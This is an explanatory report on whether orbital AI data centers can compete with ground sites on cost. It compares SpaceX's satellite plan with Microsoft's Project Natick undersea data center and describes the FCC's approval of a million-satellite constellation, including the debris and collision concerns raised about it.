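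Other estimates of the cost of a data center on the ground vary widely. The property firm JLL forecasts an average of $11,300 per kilowatt in 2026 for the shell and core, before land and much of the equipment that AI needs, according to New Space Economy. Van Berkel, using data from Nvidia and the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a whole one-gigawatt site costs $35 billion to $60 billion, or $35,000 to $60,000 per kilowatt, plus about $900 per kilowatt a year to run. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a new one-gigawatt site could cost nearly $100 billion, about half of it for computing. As chips cost more, the choice between ground and orbit has a smaller proportional effect on the total cost.

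The totals in the table flatter the satellite, because it lasts about five years and the building lasts about 15. To compare them fairly, an accountant turns each purchase into a yearly payment that covers both repayment and interest:

yearly cost = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here C is the purchase price, r is the yearly cost of borrowing and raising money, and n is the number of years the purchase lasts. Nishball and colleagues set r at 10.3% for the ground and 15% for orbit, where investors would want a higher return because of the risk. Each dollar spent on the building then costs about 13 cents a year, and each dollar spent on the satellite and its launch costs about 30 cents. A satellite that costs eight times as much as the equivalent share of a building therefore costs about 17 times as much per year.

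Nishball and colleagues estimate that an hour on one GPU costs $8.64 in orbit and $2.37 on the ground, including chips and running costs. When they also account for GPU failures and time lost to radiation, the estimates rise to $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on the ground.

### What the free electricity is worth

SpaceX's target of 100 watts per kilogram means launching 10 kilograms for every kilowatt. AI1, at 70 kilowatts per ton, needs about 14 kilograms, and Turyshev uses 40 kilograms as a typical figure. The launch bill depends on both the weight and the price:

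| Launch price per kg | 10 kg per kW (SpaceX's target) | 14.3 kg per kW (AI1) | 40 kg per kW (Turyshev) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,700 | $27,000 | $38,600 | $108,000 |
| $1,500 | $15,000 | $21,400 | $60,000 |
| $200 | $2,000 | $2,900 | $8,000 |
| $100 | $1,000 | $1,400 | $4,000 |

Against this, the satellite saves its owner an electricity bill. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour:

1 kilowatt × 8,760 hours × $0.08 = about $700 a year, or $3,500 over five years.

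At SpaceX's target weight, the saving covers the launch only if the launch price is below $350 per kilogram. The limit is about $245 for AI1 and less than $90 for Turyshev's satellite. At these limits, the launch uses up the whole saving, leaving nothing to pay for the satellite.

The satellite also replaces the building and its cooling system, which cost $12,500 per kilowatt by SemiAnalysis's figures. Because the building lasts three times as long as a five-year satellite, only about half of that cost, including interest, belongs in the comparison. With electricity added, SpaceX can spend roughly $10,000 per kilowatt to build, launch and operate a satellite before orbit becomes more expensive than the ground. Deutsche Bank expects AI1 to cost about $13,000 per kilowatt in 2029 without its computers, according to 龙's Wallstreetcn report, *5年内逼近，10年内超越地面数据中心！这家投行搭了太空数据中心的成本模型*. On those numbers,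 AI1 would cost more than a ground site with an ordinary grid connection even if the launch were free.

Turyshev expresses the break-even condition per kilogram:

(launch price + satellite price) × kilograms per kilowatt ≤ cost of ground infrastructure per kilowatt

Turyshev estimates that ground infrastructure for AI costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, not counting the chips. To match that, a satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt must cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. AI1's published weight is lower per kilowatt, which raises the limit to between $700 and $2,800 per kilogram. Each $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links or operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram for the heavier satellite and $70 for AI1.

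### What a launch costs now, and what Starship must achieve

Published prices for SpaceX's current rockets range from about $1,400 to $3,600 per kilogram. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used $3,600 for a Falcon 9 whose booster returns. SemiAnalysis puts Falcon 9 at $1,400 to $1,800, and Barclays puts the larger Falcon Heavy at about $1,500. The often-quoted $2,700 is an older Falcon 9 list price of $62 million divided by a full load of 22.8 tons. Much of the spread probably comes from different assumptions about how full the rocket is and whether it carries less so that the booster can return.

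SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost, while Google and Starcloud would have to pay SpaceX's price or find another rocket. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates that up to 75% of SpaceX's launch price is profit. If 75% of the $3,600-per-kilogram price were profit, a Falcon 9 launch would cost SpaceX about $900 per kilogram, which is still far too much for an orbital data center.

Forethought estimated what Starship would cost per flight if the rocket costs $90 million to build, including $60 million for the booster. The last column shows the result recalculated for a load of 100 tons instead of the 150 to 200 tons Forethought assumed. SpaceX's current version is supposed to carry close to 100 tons.

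| How often SpaceX reuses Starship | Cost per flight | Forethought's cost per kg | Cost per kg at 100 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $95 million | $475 | $950 |
| Booster flies 10 times, upper stage once | $41 million | $228 | $410 |
| Both stages fly 10 times | $14 million | $93 | $140 |
| Both stages fly 25 times | $7.6 million | $51 | $76 |
| Both stages fly 100 times | $2.9 million | $19 | $29 |

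SpaceX has flown Falcon boosters more than 30 times, so 25 flights is a reasonable goal for Starship's booster. It is less certain that the upper stage can be reused that often, since it returns from orbit and comes back much faster and hotter than the booster. Fuel and ground operations alone would cost about $2 million a flight, or about $13 per kilogram for a 150-ton payload, so launch could not cost less than that.

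These estimates are for a mature rocket. Deutsche Bank starts much higher, at $4,933 per kilogram for early flights without a reusable upper stage, probably because few flights share the fixed costs. It then assumes $398 with partial reuse and $170 with full reuse.

Google's researchers approached the question through history. They calculated that SpaceX's lowest price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total weight it has launched doubled. Starting from Falcon Heavy's $1,800, when SpaceX had launched about 400 tons, the price would reach their $200 threshold after almost ten doublings:

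$1,800 × 0.8^9.85 = $200, after about 370,000 tons.

That would take roughly 1,800 Starship flights of 200 tons, or 180 a year until about 2035. At $200 per kilogram, launching a kilowatt of satellite would cost about $810 for each year of its life, while American data centers pay $570 to $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity. The comparison omits the cost of building the satellite, so at that price launch would no longer be the main obstacle, but orbit could still be more expensive overall. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that theirs is not a full economic study.

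SpaceX's prices have already fallen less than this curve predicts. By March 2026 it had launched about 7,400 tons, a little over four doublings, which should have brought the price down to about $700. Customers still pay at least twice that. SpaceX may have kept the savings as profit, since it has little competition, or Falcon's costs may be as low as they can go. Prices have fallen in large jumps when a new rocket arrived, so Starship could bring them back down to the curve.

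### Why the estimates disagree

Brendan Lynch, an analyst at Barclays, was the source of the claim circulating in June 2026 that orbit costs three times as much per megawatt. According to 董, in *巴克莱：太空数据中心成本是地面三倍，十年内难撼传统玩家* for Wallstreetcn, Lynch estimated that an orbital data center costs about $50 million per megawatt, and that one gigawatt would cost $51 billion over five years in orbit and $16 billion on the ground. Forethought allows $25.6 billion for the computing hardware alone, so Lynch's ground figure almost certainly excludes the chips.

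Edison Yu and colleagues at Deutsche Bank compared the costs of computing in orbit and on Earth, excluding computing hardware. They found that orbit costs 6 times as much with existing rockets and satellites, but they expect the ratio to fall to 1.2 in 2029 and 0.6 in 2032. The consulting firm BCG included the chips, compared costs over 20 years, and found that orbit currently costs 2.5 to 3 times as much. *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a later paper by Turyshev, which found that orbit would still cost 19% to 29% more at a launch price of $100 per kilogram.

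| Estimate | Chips included? | Launch price per kg | Orbit's cost ÷ ground cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues, 2026 | yes | $1,400–1,800 | more than 4 |
| BCG, today | yes | about $1,500 | 2.5–3 |
| Barclays, via 董, today | probably not | about $1,500 | more than 3 |
| Deutsche Bank, via 龙, existing designs | no | $1,429 | about 6 |
| Deutsche Bank, 2029 | no | $398 | 1.2 |
| Deutsche Bank, 2032 | no | $170 | 0.6 |
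| Forethought, cautious case | yes | $250 | 1.3 |
| Forethought, middle case | yes | $100 | 0.9 |
| Turyshev's later paper, via Tomaswick | yes | $100 | 1.2–1.3 |

Much of the disagreement about today's costs comes from differences in what analysts count. By SemiAnalysis's figures alone, orbit costs 2.9 times as much as Earth in total spending over five years, more than 4 times as much per hour of working GPU, and 8 times as much when only the satellite and its launch are compared with the building. Articles that give ratios as different as "three times" and "six times" may therefore be describing similar satellites.

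Deutsche Bank's forecast depends heavily on how long a data-center building lasts. Its estimate for computing on the ground includes the full construction cost in a five-year comparison, although the building would still be standing afterwards. If the building lasts 15 years and the cost of capital is 10.3%, computing in orbit would cost nearly twice as much as on the ground in 2029 and about the same in 2032. Using the later, lighter AI3 satellite, at about $9 billion per gigawatt, would still be cheaper than computing on the ground.

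The bank also assumes that SpaceX will learn to make satellites cheaply. Its figures for existing designs imply a weight of about 45 kilograms per kilowatt, three times the published figure for AI1. It expects the price of radiators to fall from $8,000 per square meter in 2027 to $1,000 for AI3. For a satellite with AI1's 110 square meters of radiator, that would cut the radiator cost from about $7,300 to $900 per kilowatt. Such a fall is plausible if SpaceX makes thousands of satellites, but nobody has mass-produced radiators of this kind.

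Forethought and Turyshev reach different answers at the same launch price, $100 per kilogram. At that price, launching even a heavy satellite of 40 kilograms per kilowatt would cost only $4,000 per kilowatt, so most of their disagreement must concern the satellite, its lifetime and the replacement of its computers. Forethought assumes the satellite runs for five years, while Turyshev's later paper assumes the operator replaces the computers every four. If robots swapped the computers and left the solar panels in place, the weight launched would fall by 43%, but the cost per calculation would fall by only 10% because the new chips are so expensive.

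Satellite failures also raise the cost. With launches 67% cheaper and satellites half as heavy as today, BCG calculates that computing in orbit would cost 1.8 times as much as on the ground if 30% of satellites fail, and 1.5 times as much if 10% fail. With a fully successful Starship and larger satellites, the ratio falls to between 1.1 and 1.2. Nishball and colleagues are more optimistic about satellite lifetimes, assuming that from 2032 repair robots will double them to 10 years, but they still do not expect equal costs until about 2040.

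Lynch's estimate, by contrast, may overstate the cost of computing in orbit. Lynch says that space needs radiation-hardened chips, which are more than 100 times slower than ordinary ones, but Google's proton test and Starcloud's working H100 suggest that ordinary chips would work there, at least for answering requests.

### What a year's delay costs

Nishball and colleagues estimate that bringing 200 megawatts of AI computing online six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million, or $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt. At that rate, a year's delay costs more than five years of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Developers can therefore afford to pay more for power that is available sooner.

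Grid connections in northern Virginia now take about seven years, according to Nishball and colleagues. They expect American grids to run out of spare capacity in 2027 and to be about 40 gigawatts short by 2030. Lynch found that nearly half of 16 gigawatts of planned American data centers had met obstacles such as local opposition, zoning rules and environmental reviews, and that only 5 gigawatts were under construction.

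But orbit has to be quicker than every alternative on the ground, and developers have several:

| Source of power | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | $12,000–15,000 per kW to build the data center | waits of five years or more in some regions |
| Former bitcoin mines | $10,000–15,000 per kW to build the data center | about 8 GW available by 2028 |
| On-site generation, mostly gas | $15,000–20,000 per kW to build; 11–17 cents per kWh | new turbines take four to seven years |
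| Solar panels and batteries | about 41 cents per kWh on average | high cost; about two years to permit and build |

Former bitcoin mines are useful because they already have grid connections. Large gas turbines have long waiting lists, but developers can also buy engines and other generators from different suppliers. Nishball and colleagues expect on-site power to supply half of all new AI data-center capacity by 2028, up from less than 7% in 2025. SpaceX's own AI business reportedly used hundreds of megawatts of gas generation to open its Memphis sites quickly.

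*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) adds the value of the computing lost during construction to the price of energy. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, simulated solar panels with batteries, off-grid gas and grid power across the continental United States. Each system had to serve the same computers with the same reliability.

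Solar with batteries was rarely the cheapest source of energy, but once the researchers counted the lost computing, it became the cheapest option in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas equipment arrives sooner. The winning design sends direct current from the panels to the computers, without converting it to alternating current and back. Skipping the conversion saved an average of 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, which implies that energy cost about 50 cents per kilowatt-hour with the conversion and 41 cents without it.

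At 41 cents per kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt of computing would use about $18,000 of electricity in five years, about five times the $3,500 calculated earlier. In a later paper, Turyshev found that, with launches at $100 per kilogram, orbit breaks even when electricity on the ground costs about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the only quick way to power a data center on Earth were an average American solar site with enough batteries to run without the grid, computing in orbit could cost less.

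Developers can do better than an average site, though, by building where it is sunny and keeping gas generators for long cloudy spells. Forethought estimates that a one-gigawatt hybrid site of this kind would cost $36.8 billion over five years, slightly less than a grid-connected site at $37.6 billion. A site relying entirely on solar and batteries would cost $42.5 billion.

Remote data centers on Earth would also compete with orbital ones for customers. Work that can wait a little, such as translating documents or generating video in batches, could run on a satellite or in a desert hundreds of kilometers from the nearest city, and technicians could still replace a broken chip at the desert site. BCG expects work that can tolerate delay to make up 40% to 45% of the AI data-center market by 2030.

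The supply of chips may limit data centers more than power does, and launching satellites would not increase that supply. Nishball and colleagues project that data-center capacity outside China could grow from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 gigawatts in 2030, and that chipmakers will not be able to make enough chips to fill it for the next few years.

### Musk's deadline

Musk forecasts that orbit will be the cheapest place for AI by early 2029 at the latest, which is earlier than almost any of these analysts expect. On the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in February, he went further and predicted that within five years SpaceX would launch more AI capacity every year than the cumulative total on Earth, which he put at "a few hundred gigawatts per year".

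Forethought is the most sympathetic to the plan. It thinks computing in orbit could cost the same as on Earth within three to five years of May 2026 if Starship stays on schedule, but doubts that satellites will provide a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030. Deutsche Bank expects orbital computing to become cheaper in 2032. BCG does not expect equal costs this decade, and Lynch sees no threat to conventional data-center companies for ten years.

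Nishball and colleagues also modeled an "Elon Musk" case, with assumptions chosen to resemble Musk's own, in which data-center construction on the ground peaks in 2028 and Terafab succeeds. Computing in orbit still misses the 2029 deadline, but its cost comes close to that of computing on the ground by the early 2030s, partly because building on the ground becomes more expensive.

However, SpaceX does not have to undercut the cheapest site on Earth to make money. BCG thinks satellites could take 10% to 15% of the AI data-center market by 2040 while costing more, by handling work that can wait and by serving governments that want to keep data out of foreign networks and companies that process images taken in space. Shortages of computing capacity could help SpaceX sooner by raising rents. Google's contract with SpaceX works out at about $11.50 per GPU-hour and Anthropic's at about $5.30, although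 their chips may differ from the B300s in SemiAnalysis's study. Google's rate would just cover the $10.91 that a GPU-hour in orbit costs today. A competitor that can provide the same hour on the ground for $2.49 would make a much larger profit at that rate, so high rents give SpaceX's competitors a strong reason to build more data centers on Earth.

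## What does Microsoft's undersea data center show?

From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed steel tube on the sea floor off Scotland. They failed about an eighth as often as similar servers in an ordinary building, but the company then gave up on undersea data centers, which critics of SpaceX's filing see as a warning. Their comparison is strong on upgrades and cost but weak on repairs, because the sealed servers needed very few.

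### Who made the comparison

*SpaceX's orbital data centers could face same hurdles* (Brock, Reuters, 1 April 2026), published the day the filing became news, reported that five data-center specialists considered Microsoft's Project Natick a cautionary tale for SpaceX. They argued that both designs rely on modules that are expensive to deploy and impossible to expand, repair or upgrade afterwards, although the AI industry considers all three capabilities critical. Roy Chua, founder of the research firm AvidThink, said these problems were "likely to be more severe in space".

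Tim Farrar, an independent satellite analyst, accepted that such systems can work but questioned "whether it makes sense economically versus simply building more capacity on the ground".

### What Microsoft built

Sean James, a Microsoft employee who had served on a US Navy submarine, proposed undersea data centers in an internal paper in 2013. About half of the world's people live within 200 kilometers of the sea, so offshore data centers would be close to many users. Cold seawater would also cool the servers cheaply.

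Microsoft's first vessel was a small capsule, which spent 105 days of 2015 about 9 meters down off the Pacific coast of the United States, according to DCD's *Building underwater*, a trade-press report. (Brock dates the Scottish vessel to 2015, probably by confusing it with this one.) The second, called Northern Isles, was four times as large and had more than 36 times the computing power, as Microsoft Research put it. Microsoft gives these details:

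- Size: 12.2 meters long and 2.8 meters across, about the size of a shipping container
- Computers: 864 servers in 12 racks
- Power: 240 kilowatts from the Orkney Islands' grid, which runs on renewable energy
- Depth: 117 feet, or 36 meters
- Air inside: dry nitrogen at normal atmospheric pressure
- Time on the sea floor: 1 June 2018 to 9 July 2020

Naval Group, a French company that makes submarines, built the vessel and adapted a submarine cooling system for it. Pipes carried seawater through a radiator on the back of each rack and out again. One cable brought in electricity and carried data to and from the shore. Lowering the vessel took ten winches, a crane, a barge and a remotely operated vehicle, according to Microsoft, and the crew needed unusually calm seas.

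Microsoft designed the vessel to run for up to five years without maintenance. The company would then raise it, put in new computers and sink it again, for a total life of at least 20 years.

### How reliable the servers were

The one-eighth figure comes from a small number of failures. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives the counts for 25 months of unattended running:

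- Under the sea: 6 failures ÷ 855 servers = 0.7%
- On land: 8 failures ÷ 135 servers = 5.9%
- Ratio: 5.9 ÷ 0.7 = 8.4

DCD counts nine fewer servers in the vessel than Microsoft does, but this barely changes the result. The sealed servers almost certainly did last longer, because chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this wide. The size of their advantage is uncertain because there were only 14 failures in all. A standard calculation puts the true ratio of failure rates between about 3 and 24.

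It is less clear why the undersea servers did better. When Microsoft raised the vessel, it suspected two main causes, that nitrogen corrodes parts less than oxygen does and that no technicians were there to bump the equipment. DCD adds the steady temperature of the sea as a third. The servers on land had both ordinary air and human visitors, so the experiment could not separate these causes. "We have to figure out what exactly gives us this benefit," said Spencer Fowers, one of the researchers.

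### Why Microsoft stopped

Microsoft confirmed to DCD in June 2024 that Project Natick had ended (Oladimeji, 2024, *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no longer active*). By then Natick had been quiet for years. "I'm not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world," said Noelle Walsh, who ran the company's cloud operations. Walsh said that the project had worked and that Microsoft would apply elsewhere what it had learned about vibration and operating below sea level. Walsh did not directly explain why the project ended, but said that the company's research had become "very focused". Microsoft still describes Natick as a research platform, and repeated that to Reuters in 2026.

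Others gave more specific reasons. Two unnamed sources with knowledge of the project told Brock that customers did not want more undersea capacity and that it cost more than building on land. The cost might have fallen at scale, but reaching that scale would have taken tens of billions of dollars. Mark Seymour, an engineer at Cadence Design Systems, said in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* that undersea servers are hard to service and upgrade.

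Microsoft had sounded much more confident in 2020, when it called undersea data centers economically practical. Ben Cutler, who led Natick, said then that an economic model showed how low the server failure rate had to be for an undersea data center to match one on land, and that Northern Isles had done considerably better than that. But his comparison was about failures, and Data Center Knowledge noted at the time that Microsoft had not said whether the whole system cost less. The two unnamed sources are therefore the best evidence on cost. Their account fits Microsoft's decision not to continue, since a company building data centers that fast would have had good reason to keep going if undersea ones had been cheaper.

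Microsoft had sketched a follow-up design, which DCD described as a steel frame 300 meters long that would hold 12 cylinders and draw about 5 megawatts. SpaceX's two Memphis data centers draw about 200 times as much power.

### China continued

Chinese companies have built undersea data centers for paying customers. Beijing Highlander, a marine technology company, announced plans for 100 undersea data cabins, then sank a 1,433-ton cabin off the island of Hainan in 2023. A larger project off Lingang, a district of Shanghai, began operating in May 2026. It lies about 10 kilometers offshore and gets its electricity directly from a wind farm.

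Reports usually give Lingang's capacity as 24 megawatts, a hundred times that of Northern Isles. How much of this is installed is uncertain. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) calls the 24 megawatts "planned", and offshoreWIND.biz's *China Puts 'World's First' Offshore Wind-Powered Underwater Data Centre into Operation* (2026) describes a first phase of only 2.3 megawatts. Tom's Hardware's *China says 'world's first' offshore wind-powered underwater data center has entered full operation* puts the number of servers at nearly 2,000, which could fit either figure:

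- 24 megawatts ÷ 2,000 = 12 kilowatts per server, typical of a machine with eight AI processors
- 2.3 megawatts ÷ 2,000 = 1.2 kilowatts per server, typical of more ordinary machines

The project cost 1.6 billion yuan, or about $228 million. If that covers the full 24 megawatts, it comes to $9,500 per kilowatt, less than the $12,500 SemiAnalysis estimated for a building on land. The total almost certainly leaves out most of the computers, since 24 megawatts of AI servers would cost more than three times as much as the whole project. Still, the figure suggests that an undersea data center doesn't have to cost much more than one on land, at least in China.

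The developers say that Lingang uses 22.8% less electricity than a data center on land, with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of about 1.15. PUE is a data center's total power divided by the power its computers use, so 1.0 would be perfect. The two figures together reveal what the developers compared it with:

1.15 ÷ (1 − 0.228) = 1.49

That is an ordinary data center. Google and Meta use only 7% to 10% of their electricity for cooling, so they already do about as well on land as Lingang does in the sea.

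China's progress suggests there is some demand for undersea computing. China Telecom, for example, has put a computing cluster in Lingang. But a state-owned construction company helped build the project. In Ammon News' *World's first wind-powered underwater datacentre starts operating in China* (2026), a repost of a Guardian article, Hanjiang Dong of Hong Kong Polytechnic University listed policy support among the reasons China went further than Microsoft. A project with such backing can go ahead without being the cheapest choice.

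### How well the comparison holds

| | Northern Isles | AI1 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 240 kilowatts | 120 kilowatts on average |
| Racks | 12 | about 1 |
| Source of electricity | cable from the grid | its own solar panels |
| Cooling | seawater | radiators |
| Planned time without repair | up to 5 years | about 5 years, if it lasts as long as a Starlink satellite |
| Afterwards | raise it and fit new computers | burns up in the atmosphere |

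**Sealed running.** This is where Natick helps SpaceX most. AI1 will have no technicians to jostle it and very little oxygen to corrode it, so both of Microsoft's suspected causes should carry over to orbit. Suppose that they cut GPU failures as much as they cut server failures. Forethought's rate of 9% a year would fall to about 1.1%, and the share of GPUs still working after five years would be

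0.989⁵ = 95%, instead of 62%.

That is probably too hopeful. Northern Isles held ordinary servers in racks that drew 20 kilowatts each, and AI1 would put six times as much power through a single rack. GPUs under such heavy load may fail for reasons unrelated to air or people. Northern Isles also stayed underwater for only two of its planned five years.

As the specialists said, nobody could repair Northern Isles on the sea floor, but this hardly mattered because only 0.7% of its servers failed in two years, and Microsoft took those offline. For a larger fault, such as a cooling failure, a barge could raise the vessel in a day. Subsea Cloud, a Texas company, said in 2022 that it could lift one of its planned undersea pods, replace servers and put it back in six to eight hours. Quartz points out that replacing hardware in orbit means launching another satellite.

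On upgrades, Natick supports the doubters, and orbit looks worse than the sea. AI chips improve every year, but Brock says an undersea data center or a satellite might be replaced only every five to seven years. The sources told Brock that customers preferred buildings on land because they could upgrade them faster and more cheaply as AI advanced. A sealed design can age quickly. Northern Isles' entire 240-kilowatt supply would now run only one Nvidia GB300 rack, which draws 140 kilowatts. Microsoft could have reused the steel vessel three times, but SpaceX will have to replace the solar panels and radiators along with the chips.

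Natick provides almost no evidence about how well SpaceX can cool data centers in orbit. The 2015 capsule reached a PUE of 1.07 because cold water carried its heat away, but AI1 will have to rely on radiators.

Putting a data center under the sea cost Microsoft more than building one on land. The difference is much larger for SpaceX. By SemiAnalysis's figures, a satellite and its launch cost about eight times as much as the equivalent share of a building. The research firm MoffettNathanson estimated in February that a million satellites would cost trillions of dollars and take 3,000 Starship launches a year. That launch rate would replace the whole constellation every five years if each flight carried about 67 satellites.

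However, SpaceX is better placed than Microsoft was to reduce the cost, because it owns the rockets and needs a cheap Starship for Starlink anyway. The tens of billions that Microsoft would have had to spend are also less daunting to a company that expects $35 billion to $40 billion in capital expenditure in a single quarter. Willingness to spend would remove one obstacle that stopped Natick, but it would not make the satellites profitable.

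Musk says demand will not be a problem, because a world full of robots and self-driving cars will need more AI than the Earth's energy can support. That forecast is extreme, but power supply is a real difference between the two projects. Northern Isles could save land, water and some cooling, but it ran on electricity from the local grid, so it would have offered little to a customer who was short of power. AI1 would bring its own power supply at a time when some American developers wait years for a grid connection. The lack of interest in Natick is therefore weak evidence about demand for Starmind.

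SpaceX could also fill satellites with its own work, such as running Grok. But Microsoft had that option too, and more than 18 groups inside the company used Northern Isles before Microsoft dropped the idea of undersea data centers.

Natick did not test whether servers can withstand radiation or a launch. 36 meters of seawater shielded its servers from radiation, and the Northern Isles data center traveled from France to Orkney by truck.

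## Who must approve a million satellites, and what harm could they do?

The FCC approved up to one million Starmind satellites without an environmental review on 25 November 2026, ten months after SpaceX applied. SpaceX still needs permission for many more Starship flights, and the FCC has yet to decide how the company may dispose of some satellites. If each satellite lasts five years, about 550 would burn up in the atmosphere every day once the constellation was complete. Dead satellites could also cause collisions, and working ones would leave trails across telescope images.

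### What SpaceX asked for

SpaceX applied on 30 January for satellites between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up, some in sun-synchronous orbits and some in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which opened the case for comment five days later, SpaceX wanted the agency to

- consider the application by itself, outside the "processing round" in which it compares rival requests for the same frequencies
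- set no deadlines for launching the satellites
- require no bond, which a company forfeits if it fails to launch
- accept less detail about radio beams and orbits than its form demands.

Well over a thousand public comments followed, according to DarkSky International, Environment America and PEER's *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026). (PEER is Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility.) On 16 March the company answered its critics in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which includes a sample layout:

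| Altitude | Tilt to the equator | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | about 30° | 249,750 |
| 707–744 km | about 98° (sun-synchronous) | 244,882 |
| 946–978 km | about 30° | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 km | about 99° (sun-synchronous) | 253,858 |

Half of these satellites would orbit at a tilt of 30 degrees, where they would not get near-constant sunlight. They would need larger batteries than AI1 needs in a dawn-dusk orbit, or have to stop computing for up to a third of the time. In return, they would pass over the tropics at all hours of the day, including midday.

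### What the FCC granted

The FCC called its decision "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part", with conditions, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026).

| | SpaceX's request | FCC's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | up to 1 million | up to 1 million |
| Altitude | 500–2,000 km | 500–1,002 km |
| Launch deadlines | none | four, from 2033 to 2040 |
| Radio | backup links, with no protection from interference | the same, for backup and emergency control only |
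| Disposal | exemption so that some satellites need not re-enter the atmosphere | deferred |

The new upper limit matches the top of SpaceX's sample layout, so it probably changed little for the company. But it rules out the dawn-dusk orbits above roughly 1,400 kilometers that avoid the Earth's shadow all year.

The FCC refused to exempt SpaceX from deadlines. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, gives three of them, and CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* adds the one in 2035:

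- November 2033: one satellite
- November 2035: 100,000
- November 2038: 500,000
- November 2040: all one million

These deadlines are lenient. The FCC's long-standing rule gave companies six years to launch half of a constellation and nine years to finish it, while SpaceX has twelve and fourteen. SpaceX's deadlines match those of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, so the FCC very likely borrowed them.

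Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* notes that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million. SpaceX probably doesn't have to, because when a company misses a deadline, the FCC normally reduces the license to the number of satellites already in use.

SpaceX would find it hard to use the whole license. It would have to add 250,000 satellites a year between the last two deadlines, while also replacing old ones. The license also lasts only 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If that happens in 2027, the license will expire in 2042, two years after the final deadline.

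The FCC in effect granted that waiver by deciding the case outside a processing round. It is unclear whether the FCC also waived the bond. The standard bond for a system like this has been at most $5 million, which would hardly influence a company that spent $19.6 billion on long-lived assets in one quarter.

### What Amazon and Viasat objected to

Viasat, which competes with Starlink, as Amazon does, warned that Starmind would interfere with other satellites in the Ka band, a range of radio frequencies used for satellite internet. SpaceX replied that Viasat had wrongly assumed that every satellite would transmit all the time. Starmind will send its data by laser and switch on a radio only to fix a faulty laser link. The FCC mostly settled Viasat's radio complaint by writing that limit on radio use into the license and requiring SpaceX to immediately stop any transmission that causes documented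 harmful interference.

Amazon argued that SpaceX was unlikely to build the constellation and that approving it would harm competition. SpaceX called this a contradiction, but a company can shut out rivals by reserving more than it will use. SpaceX's better reply was that it had not asked for exclusive use of any orbit or frequency. It also pointed out that Amazon had launched only 180 of the 3,236 satellites in its own license.

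The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, took SpaceX's side before the agency had decided the case. On 11 March, he wrote on X that Amazon should focus on its shortfall of roughly 1,000 satellites "rather than spending their time and resources filing petitions".

### Collisions

About 15,000 satellites were in orbit in 2026, up from about 1,400 active ones in 2015, according to Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*. SpaceX owns more than 11,000 of them. Adding a million would multiply the total by almost 70.

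SpaceX calculated that its satellites would fill only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. It treated each orbit in the sample layout as a tube one kilometer across:

1,544 orbits × about 35,000 cubic kilometers = 54 million cubic kilometers, out of 1.1 trillion.

The arithmetic is right, but the result is a poor measure of danger, as the Center for Space Environmentalism (2026), an advocacy group, told the FCC. Two satellites collide when they both reach the point where their paths cross at the same time. The risk depends on how many objects share the same narrow bands, and SpaceX wants to pack its satellites into a few such bands. In the sun-synchronous groups, each ring would hold about 11,000 satellites spaced 4 kilometers apart, with the next ring less than 2 kilometers above.

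SpaceX plans to choose orbital tilts that keep neighboring rings turning together, so that satellites stay a predictable distance apart. This can work within each group, but not between the 30-degree and sun-synchronous groups, because the Earth's bulge turns the 30-degree orbits west by about 6 degrees a day and the sun-synchronous ones east by about 1 degree. The two lower groups overlap between 707 and 718 kilometers, where their satellites would cross at more than 8 kilometers per second.

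Working satellites can dodge. SpaceX reported about 144,000 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to May 2025, when it had roughly 7,000 Starlink satellites. At that rate:

- Per satellite: 144,000 × 2 ÷ 7,000 = 41 maneuvers a year
- For a million satellites: 41 million a year, or about 110,000 a day

Software already plans these maneuvers, so the number alone doesn't make the system unworkable. Satellites that can no longer steer are more dangerous. The Center for Space Environmentalism calculates that even if SpaceX disposed of 99% of a million satellites, 10,000 dead ones would remain. SpaceX says only one of its more than 10,000 satellites in orbit is inactive, which would suggest about 100 in a million.

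SpaceX's figure is encouraging but leaves out satellites that failed and have already burned up. Starlink flies low enough for the thin air to bring a dead satellite down within a few years. NASA's debris specialists say objects above 1,000 kilometers normally stay up for a thousand years or more. AI1's large panels would increase drag and bring it down sooner, but a dead satellite from the highest group would still sink through every ring below it.

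In the worst case, fragments from one collision would cause more collisions in a runaway cascade called Kessler syndrome. Nobody knows how many satellites at these altitudes would start such a cascade.

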